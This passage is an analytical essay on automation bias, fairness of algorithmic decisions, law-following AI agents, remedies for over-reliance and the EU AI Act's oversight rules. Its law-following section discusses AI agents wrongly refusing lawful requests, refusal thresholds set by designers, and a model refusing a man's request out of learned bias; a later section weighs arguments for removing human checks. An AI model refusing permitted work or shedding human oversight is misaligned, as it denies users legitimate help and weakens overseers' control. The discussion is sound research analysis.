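Speed assistance reads road signs or a map and warns a driver who exceeds the limit. Some versions also push back on the accelerator or restrict the car's speed. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. Unlike the tax tool's users, drivers can often see the rule for themselves on a road sign, and they can switch the system off.

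For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), observers checked the settings of cars brought in for service near Washington, DC. Visual speed warnings were on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had them, but audible warnings were on in only 14% of the 763 that had those. Many drivers may never have opened the menu, so the low figure doesn't show that the other 86% had rejected the sound. The manual for one Mazda model gives "off" as the factory setting, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible warning on.

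Drivers sound more willing in surveys. *ISA in the USA?* (2025) asked 1,802 American drivers about one of three versions of speed assistance. According to a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows*, 64% found warnings acceptable, compared with 50% for feedback through the accelerator and 52% for restricted acceleration. The gap between 64% and 14% probably reflects both the factory settings and the difference between imagining a beep and hearing one every day.

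European drivers have more experience of the technology and more complaints. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, a January 2025 survey of 1,561 British car owners, found that 46% of those with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time, mostly because they felt they didn't need it. One driver's car had displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. FIA European Bureau's *Expert Study on ADAS and DCAS* (2026) surveyed more than 13,500 motoring-club members in seven countries. Many saw speed assistance as less reliable than adaptive cruise control and used it less. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 500 German truck drivers turned off speed assistance, compared with 56% for lane-keeping assistance and 5% for emergency braking.

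Use also depends on how much trouble it is to turn a system off. Cox and colleagues found that lane-departure systems were 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to go through a settings menu to turn them off than if they could press a button. In Europe, speed assistance has to come back on each time the driver starts the car, so a driver who dislikes it must turn it off on every trip. High usage there will partly reflect drivers getting tired of doing this, so it would be a mistake to read it as approval.

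### Do people think automated decisions are fair?

Most experiments on legitimacy measure how fair people think a decision is. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 such studies with 24,578 participants. Decisions by algorithms were associated with lower ratings for justice, fairness and trust. In a 2018 experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), however, the difference depended on the task. People judged human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating workers.

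Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons makes automated government decisions seem fairer. They asked 4,250 Germans to judge three imaginary decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Half of the participants, roughly, read that a person had decided and the rest that a machine had. Each participant also saw one of five kinds of justification:

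- none
- a statement that the decision followed "applicable regulations"
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they applied to this case
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another outcome.

Overall, people rated the automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Giving reasons specific to the case raised the ratings of both, but it raised those of automated decisions more, so the gap narrowed and in some cases nearly closed.

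This is encouraging for agencies that want the public to accept automation, but it is also slightly worrying. Participants couldn't check whether the reasons were correct, so a machine that gave specific but wrong reasons might have gained just as much. They were also judging strangers' cases, and an applicant who has lost a daycare place may be harder to satisfy. The five studies in *For me or against me?* examine whether people's own outcomes explain why some surveys find algorithmic decisions unfair and others find them fair.

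People can object to an automated decision even if they don't think it is less accurate. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), participants rated the fairness of decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, with varying degrees of human involvement. They rated purely automated decisions the least fair and decisions made by a machine and a heavily involved person the most fair, ahead even of decisions made by a person alone. Perceived accuracy helped explain the high rating for joint decisions, but not the low rating for purely automated ones. A more accurate machine would therefore not necessarily seem more legitimate.

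People who prefer a machine as the decision-maker may still be dissatisfied with its decisions. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, ran a laboratory experiment on how to redistribute money. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions and thought them less fair. An agency that surveyed people before introducing such a system could overestimate how satisfied they would be with its decisions.

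### AI agents that refuse to break the law

The tax tool only gives advice, and a driver can usually override speed assistance. A proposal called law-following AI would build legal limits into AI agents themselves. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It would refuse a company's order to hide income from the tax authority, and if told to reduce the company's tax bill, it would look for deductions but would not forge invoices.

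More than forty scholars discussed AI agents that follow the law at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for them. An agent that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to commit a crime. Developers could give agents moral values to prevent this, but people disagree about morality and nobody elected the developers. Laws have democratic authority, come from a small set of recognised sources, and tend to be more precise than moral rules. When people disagree about what a law means, a court can settle it.

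The case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Officials often have legal immunity, and public funds usually pay any damages, so lawsuits deter governments less than they deter companies. The threat of prison or a ruined reputation also doesn't deter an AI agent. An agent's refusal to act would matter most where remedies come late, as they did for the people Robodebt wrongly billed.

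An agent that never breaks the law resembles perfect enforcement, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Research on speed assistance provides better evidence of this. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Most of these drivers presumably had no objection to speed limits but wanted the margin that police officers usually allow. Automation could also cause rarely enforced rules to affect people in ways that legislators never intended.

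Designers therefore have to decide how strictly an agent should obey and how it should read the law. Suppose a bylaw bans vehicles from a park, and someone asks an agent to arrange the delivery of a mobility scooter there. An agent that follows the bylaw's wording might refuse, while one that follows its purpose would probably agree. OpenAI's o3 model was already earning A+ grades on law school exams in early 2025, but greater legal skill does not remove the choice, because good lawyers still disagree about how to interpret statutes.

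Even two agents that read the law identically can give opposite answers. If an agent thinks there is a probability p that an action is illegal, it minimises expected harm by refusing whenever

**p > R ÷ (R + P)**

where

- R is the harm from wrongly refusing a lawful action
- P is the harm from wrongly permitting an unlawful one.

If a designer considers wrongful permission and wrongful refusal equally harmful, the agent refuses when the probability that an action is illegal is above 50%. If the designer considers wrongful permission nine times as harmful, the agent refuses above 10%. The first agent would go ahead with an action that has a 30% chance of being illegal and the second would refuse, but the user would see only a yes or a no.

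This weakens the argument from democratic authority, because legislators enacted the law but did not choose the threshold or the method of interpretation. A company's engineers may have chosen both. An individual user could not see some effects of these choices. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime and so refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

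### Wrongful permission and wrongful refusal

None of the studies above tested how users respond to a law-following agent's mistakes, so what follows is inference from research on other systems.

If the agent wrongly permitted an action, the mistake would probably go unnoticed. The agent would usually carry out the action without announcing that it was legal, and the user would take the absence of a refusal as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty took the absence of an alarm as a sign that they were on course. The user also wanted the action, so has no motive to look for a problem. If nobody discovers the error, the user's trust will not fall. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people had to see the correct answers before they learned to discount a chatbot that was always wrong.

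A wrongful refusal interrupts the user and blocks something they wanted, so they have a reason to question it. They may rephrase the request, try another agent or do the job themselves. Some will do the same after a correct refusal.

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unlawful. It wrongly permits 5% of the unlawful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones:

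| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 9,801 | 5 | 1 in 1,961 |
| Refusals | 95 | 99 | 51% |

Given these numbers, it is sensible for a user to question refusals but not permissions, unless a wrongful permission would be extremely harmful. But if users do this, the developer will hear about many of the 99 wrongful refusals and few, if any, of the five wrongful permissions.

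Suppose the developer responds to complaints by making the agent more lenient, which halves the wrongful refusals to about 50 and triples the wrongful permissions to 15. Users are happier and complain less. But if each wrongful refusal costs $100 and each wrongful permission costs $2,000, the change raises total harm from $19,900 to about $35,000.

The evidence from taxes and cars complicates this contrast in two ways. First, people can see that a system has refused them without seeing that the refusal was wrong. The swimmer's parents know that the tool's answer was "taxable", but they have no reason to doubt it unless they look up the 1977 ruling. The salesman's wrongly permitted deduction is easier to discover, because an auditor may examine it, while nobody has much reason to examine tax that a family has overpaid. Second, a wrongful permission can be obvious if the rule is in plain view.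 A driver whose car displays a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone can see from the street that the display is wrong.

To catch either error, people therefore need independent evidence and a reason to look at it. A refusal gives them a reason to look but no evidence. When the error lies in a designer's reading of the law, users will rarely have the evidence, because they can't see that reading or the alternatives to it. In the tax tool, the reading is hidden in the order of the questions, and in an agent it could be hidden in the training. Some users will instead trust the company or agency that provides the system, and that trust may be misplaced.

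### Does trust make these systems work or hide their errors?

One argument for building trust in such systems is that they do no good if people refuse to use them. The FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance* (2026) links drivers' views of a system's precision and safety to satisfaction, trust and, ultimately, use. Henning and Langenbach similarly argue that if the public thinks automated government procedures are unfair, people may not cooperate with them even when the results are more accurate, and that officials who expect distrust may not adopt a useful system.

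The opposing argument is that trust removes the last check on the IRS tool, because a taxpayer who trusts it will not consult the publication. The people who trust it most may also be those who can least afford a mistake. Cauble cites a 2021 survey in which lower-income taxpayers were more likely to trust the IRS to help them understand their obligations.

Both arguments can be right, because trust affects both whether people use a system and whether they check it. The argument for trust is stronger in speed assistance. The driver is still looking at the road and can notice a misread sign, so a more trusting driver loses little and may speed less. The argument is much weaker for tax guidance and AI agents, where the user may have no second source and a wrong answer can go undiscovered for years. Persuading people to trust those systems would increase use without making errors easier to find.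 It would be justified if the systems did better than whatever people would otherwise use. Knowing that would require someone other than the user to look for cases where the system wrongly said something was allowed.

Experiments could make this less speculative. Researchers could give people a legal task with real money at stake and randomly assign them to receive a correct or wrong permission, or a correct or wrong refusal, with a control group working without the machine. They would need to record who opened the relevant rule as well as who followed the machine's answer, and to make errors rarer than in most earlier experiments.

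Another experiment could keep the decisions the same and vary what people know about the designer's choices, for example by telling some that the agent refuses anything with more than a 10% chance of being illegal. To separate the three kinds of acceptance, researchers could ask participants whether the decision was correct and whether the system should have been allowed to make it, then offer some a free appeal and others a costly one. If many more people appealed when it was free, the cost of appealing would explain much of what had looked like acceptance.

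## What reduces over-reliance?

Most remedies for over-reliance either give people a reason to look at evidence they would otherwise skip or make that evidence easier to see. They all take time or effort. Some also make people reject correct output along with wrong output, so a remedy that catches more errors can still make decisions worse overall.

### Warnings and practice with real failures

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested warnings on 144 students who did a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. It gave six wrong instructions and failed to report six events. All the students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, but they received one of three kinds of training:

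| What the training said | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and these are the two errors people make | 2.59 |

Explaining omission and commission errors to students reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% to 43%. Simply ordering them to check had no reliable effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or having a second crew member help monitor. No remedy reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One possible reason is that nothing reminds people of the warning when the aid fails to report an event, whereas a wrong instruction can. The results don't show whether the warned students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

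Experiencing failures may do more than warnings to prevent omission errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). During training, some experienced missed alarms, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were just as complacent about the system's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others. In a related experiment, also with 24 people, practice with rare failures of a diagnostic aid did lead people to verify its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

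Practice therefore seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have practised. A drill in which the GPS receiver lost its signal might have taught the officers of the Royal Majesty to look for the letters "DR", but trainers can only rehearse failures they have thought of. Practising with failures can also make people trust a machine too little. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, students who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable.

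The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that, since even Skitka's best-trained students followed more than two in six wrong instructions. A reduction of a third is still useful if it takes only a few minutes of explanation. It would be much less useful if it wore off within weeks, and a single session cannot show whether it does.

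### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify their decisions may examine the evidence more carefully, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people made fewer omission and commission errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for accuracy. People who were accountable only for tracking a moving target, which was one part of the task, made more errors, as did people who weren't accountable for anything. By analogy, a clerk who answers only for the number of payments cleared per hour has little reason to check the screener.

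In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

The evidence that accountability helps professionals is weaker. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots are used to answering for their decisions, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

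Telling people that they are responsible does not seem to be enough to reduce over-reliance. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied participants who chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Telling them about possible system errors led them to check the system's recommendations more, but telling them about their own responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

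Accountability can also increase over-reliance if an employer punishes wrongful overrides more than wrongful approvals. To avoid this, the employer has to review a sample of all overrides and approvals and judge them by the same standard. This takes staff time, and it works only if the reviewers can find out what the right decision was.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display is meant to show people which cases need checking. Suppose an automated payment screener reports 99% confidence in its decisions on 900 payments and 70% on another 100. If those figures are accurate, it will make about nine errors in the first group and 30 in the second. A clerk who checks only the second group looks at a tenth of the payments but could catch about 30 of the 39 errors.

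McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots use a decision aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw it change had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a wrong response.

Researchers have more recently applied the idea to chatbots, which usually express confidence in words. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

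The main danger of displaying confidence is that the system can assign high confidence to a wrong decision. If designers misread a sanctions rule, the screener may show 99% confidence in every decision that follows from the mistake, and the display will steer the clerk away from checking those payments. People also have to notice the display, and the officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice theirs.

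### Explaining the output

Explanations can make an AI system's answers more persuasive without helping people check them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested researchers' earlier hope that people would spot an AI's errors if they could see its reasons, using tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

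Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found an exception in experiments with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve, an explanation that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced over-reliance. Tracing a marked route is much quicker than finding one. Such an explanation lowers c, the effort a check takes, in the cost-benefit condition for checking.

Newer results are mixed in a way that fits this account. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and others in which explanations did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not significantly help people reject wrong advice either.

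The most useful explanation of an automated compliance decision would probably give the exact rule and the facts the system applied it to. For example, if a tool explains that it treated a scholarship as taxable because it assumed the university would cancel it if the student couldn't compete, the taxpayer can check that assumption. But this helps only when the tool has the facts wrong. If the designers misunderstood the rule, a clear explanation of their reading may still persuade a taxpayer who doesn't know the law.

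### Requiring the person's own answer first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions, including one in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An organisation that chose a design by its user ratings could therefore pick the least effective one.

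*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the answer-first design on 240 trainee teachers in China. The main analysis included 218 of them. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random because the student's silence supposedly showed low engagement. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's choices.

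| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

A third group worked without AI. Trainees who saw misleading advice first did worse than this group, while those who answered first did about as well. Answering first therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from misleading advice. The order may not be the only cause, because only the group that saw the advice first received a prompt to reread the scenario.

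It is less clear how much people lose by answering first when the advice is good. The difference of one percentage point could be due to chance, but a larger loss is also possible. Yan's adjusted estimate corresponds to a loss of roughly four or five points, with a margin of error that runs from a small gain to a loss of about 12 points.

The AI in the experiment gave misleading advice half the time, and answering first raised accuracy by 16.2 points in those cases. Whether answering first would help with a more reliable AI depends on how much it lowers accuracy when the advice is good. If the loss is one point, answering first improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong (1 ÷ 17.2). If the loss is five points, the threshold is about 24% (5 ÷ 21.2). With an AI that was wrong in 1% of cases, answering first would lower accuracy on either assumption, and it would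 also take extra time. These calculations assume that people would react to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment.

People who answer before seeing the system's answer may then reject correct advice. This is a serious concern because studies that used this order, such as Küper and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists, found a great deal of under-reliance. Answering first makes most sense where the system is often wrong, or where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

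Yan also tested whether the procedure improved the trainees' own judgement. Two weeks later, without AI, those who had answered first got 47.2% of new scenarios right and those who had seen the advice first got 40.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Tools that question the user

Jovchevski and colleagues (2026) propose two further tools, which they hope will make users less likely to neglect the evidence or defer too much to the machine. The first is a reflection machine, which Haselager and colleagues had already suggested for medicine. It asks the user why the system made a recommendation, what else could explain the case and what the system may have overlooked. The second is a defeater, a warning built into the system that gives a reason to doubt its output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for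 a different conclusion, such as blood results more typical of condition B when the system has diagnosed condition A from a scan.

Jovchevski and colleagues did not test either tool. They cite a 2025 study by Wingerter and others of nudges to reduce automation bias with generative AI, but a nudge is much simpler than a machine that discusses someone's reasoning with them. The closest evidence elsewhere is discouraging, since the word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's experiment. A question that requires a specific answer might work better, because people can't respond to it by pressing a button.

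One objection is that people could over-rely on the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions rather than stating facts, so people have less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because they also suggest that it could point out inconsistent data or an unusual patient, and a user may reasonably assume that anything it doesn't point out is unimportant.

Like other alarms, defeaters can give mostly false warnings when errors are rare. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and its defeater appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the cases where the system is right. Only about one warning in six will then concern a real error (4% ÷ 23%). Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many warnings could overload users or become a formality. They also acknowledge that reflection takes time, so neither tool suits decisions that people must make within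 seconds.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act writes part of this research into law for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and public services. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

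The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and how much training they get. A bank could buy a well-designed screener and then give its clerks five seconds to review each payment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 can be read as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, though it does not mention the term.

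Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may try to meet the duty by just adding a notice to the manual. They leave open whether awareness is enough to reduce the bias. Skitka's results suggest that it helps in part, since students who learned about the two errors followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unreported events. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act should require measures that work, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

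The duty would be hard to enforce. One approved error does not show that an official was biased, so a court would need a record of many decisions or an expert's assessment of the working conditions, such as how quickly officials approved each case. It would also need to know what the right decisions were. Suppose an AI system selects four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider's minimum is 80%, the system fails the provider's test, but a court applying discrimination law might disagree.

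The duty could also encourage under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about Article 14 might make its system express more doubt than it should. This would harm the deployer and people who lose the benefit of a correct decision. The Act doesn't mention a bias toward under-reliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep people in control.

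Even when a system complies with Article 14, a person may not really have made the decision. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much the final loan decision depended on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a trained overseer who knows about automation bias formally approved it.

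### The case for removing the human check

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers are wrong to assume that the most serious decisions always need a person. Many laws and bills restrict automation or require human involvement, but Lobel finds almost none that require automation where it does better. Lobel thinks lawmakers should compare machines with people on accuracy, consistency, openness, how easily failures can be traced and how quickly each improves. If the machine is better by a wide enough margin, Lobel says, the law should encourage or require its use, and sometimes forbid people to intervene.

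Lobel gives the example of a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel agrees with the first veto, citing evidence that the trucks improve safety and that a human override could make the roads less safe. Another example is aviation, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

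The aviation rule is a less radical precedent than Lobel suggests, because the pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over. Lobel also cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That figure counts crashes in which the last critical failure was the driver's. It doesn't show how many of them an automated vehicle would have avoided or what new ones it would have caused.

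Deciding whether to remove a person's check requires comparing the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer, not just the machine with the person. A reviewer who is less accurate overall may still catch a few of the machine's errors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports Lobel's position better than the truck example does, because it measured how much human approval added to an automated classifier and found almost no benefit.

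An organisation that removes the check still has to audit a sample of decisions, in case the machine's error rate changes.

### Decisions that need a responsible person

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that some decisions need human judgement regardless of error rates. They start with one view of autonomous weapons, which holds that letting a machine decide to kill someone fails to respect that person's dignity because the machine can't understand the value of a life. They extend this to other decisions that could gravely affect someone's well-being. The person who makes such a decision should be able to justify it to those affected with reasons specific to their case. For example, telling a claimant that the system is usually right gives them a reason to trust it, but doesn't explain why they in particular owe money.

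This argument does not support every form of human review. Jovchevski and colleagues think an official who defers to a machine when the evidence contradicts it can be morally worse than a machine with openly delegated authority, because the official was there to exercise judgement. A clerk who approves hundreds of findings a day without reading them provides neither the accuracy Lobel wants nor the judgement Jovchevski and colleagues want.

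The two positions conflict when a human decision-maker would be conscientious but less accurate. Suppose a machine wrongly cuts off benefits in 1% of cases and careful officials do so in 3%. Insisting on officials would mean 200 more wrongful decisions in every 10,000. Those 200 people might reasonably prefer the more accurate machine to an official who could thoughtfully explain the mistake. The case for human judgement is stronger when the decision involves mercy or competing values, since there may be no agreed error rate to compare.

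An agency could let the machine decide routine cases and give anyone affected the right to a fresh decision by an official with the time and authority to disagree. That would keep much of the machine's accuracy and make a person answerable to anyone who appeals. But it wouldn't help people who don't realise the decision was wrong or can't afford to appeal, so the agency would also need to check unchallenged cases for errors.
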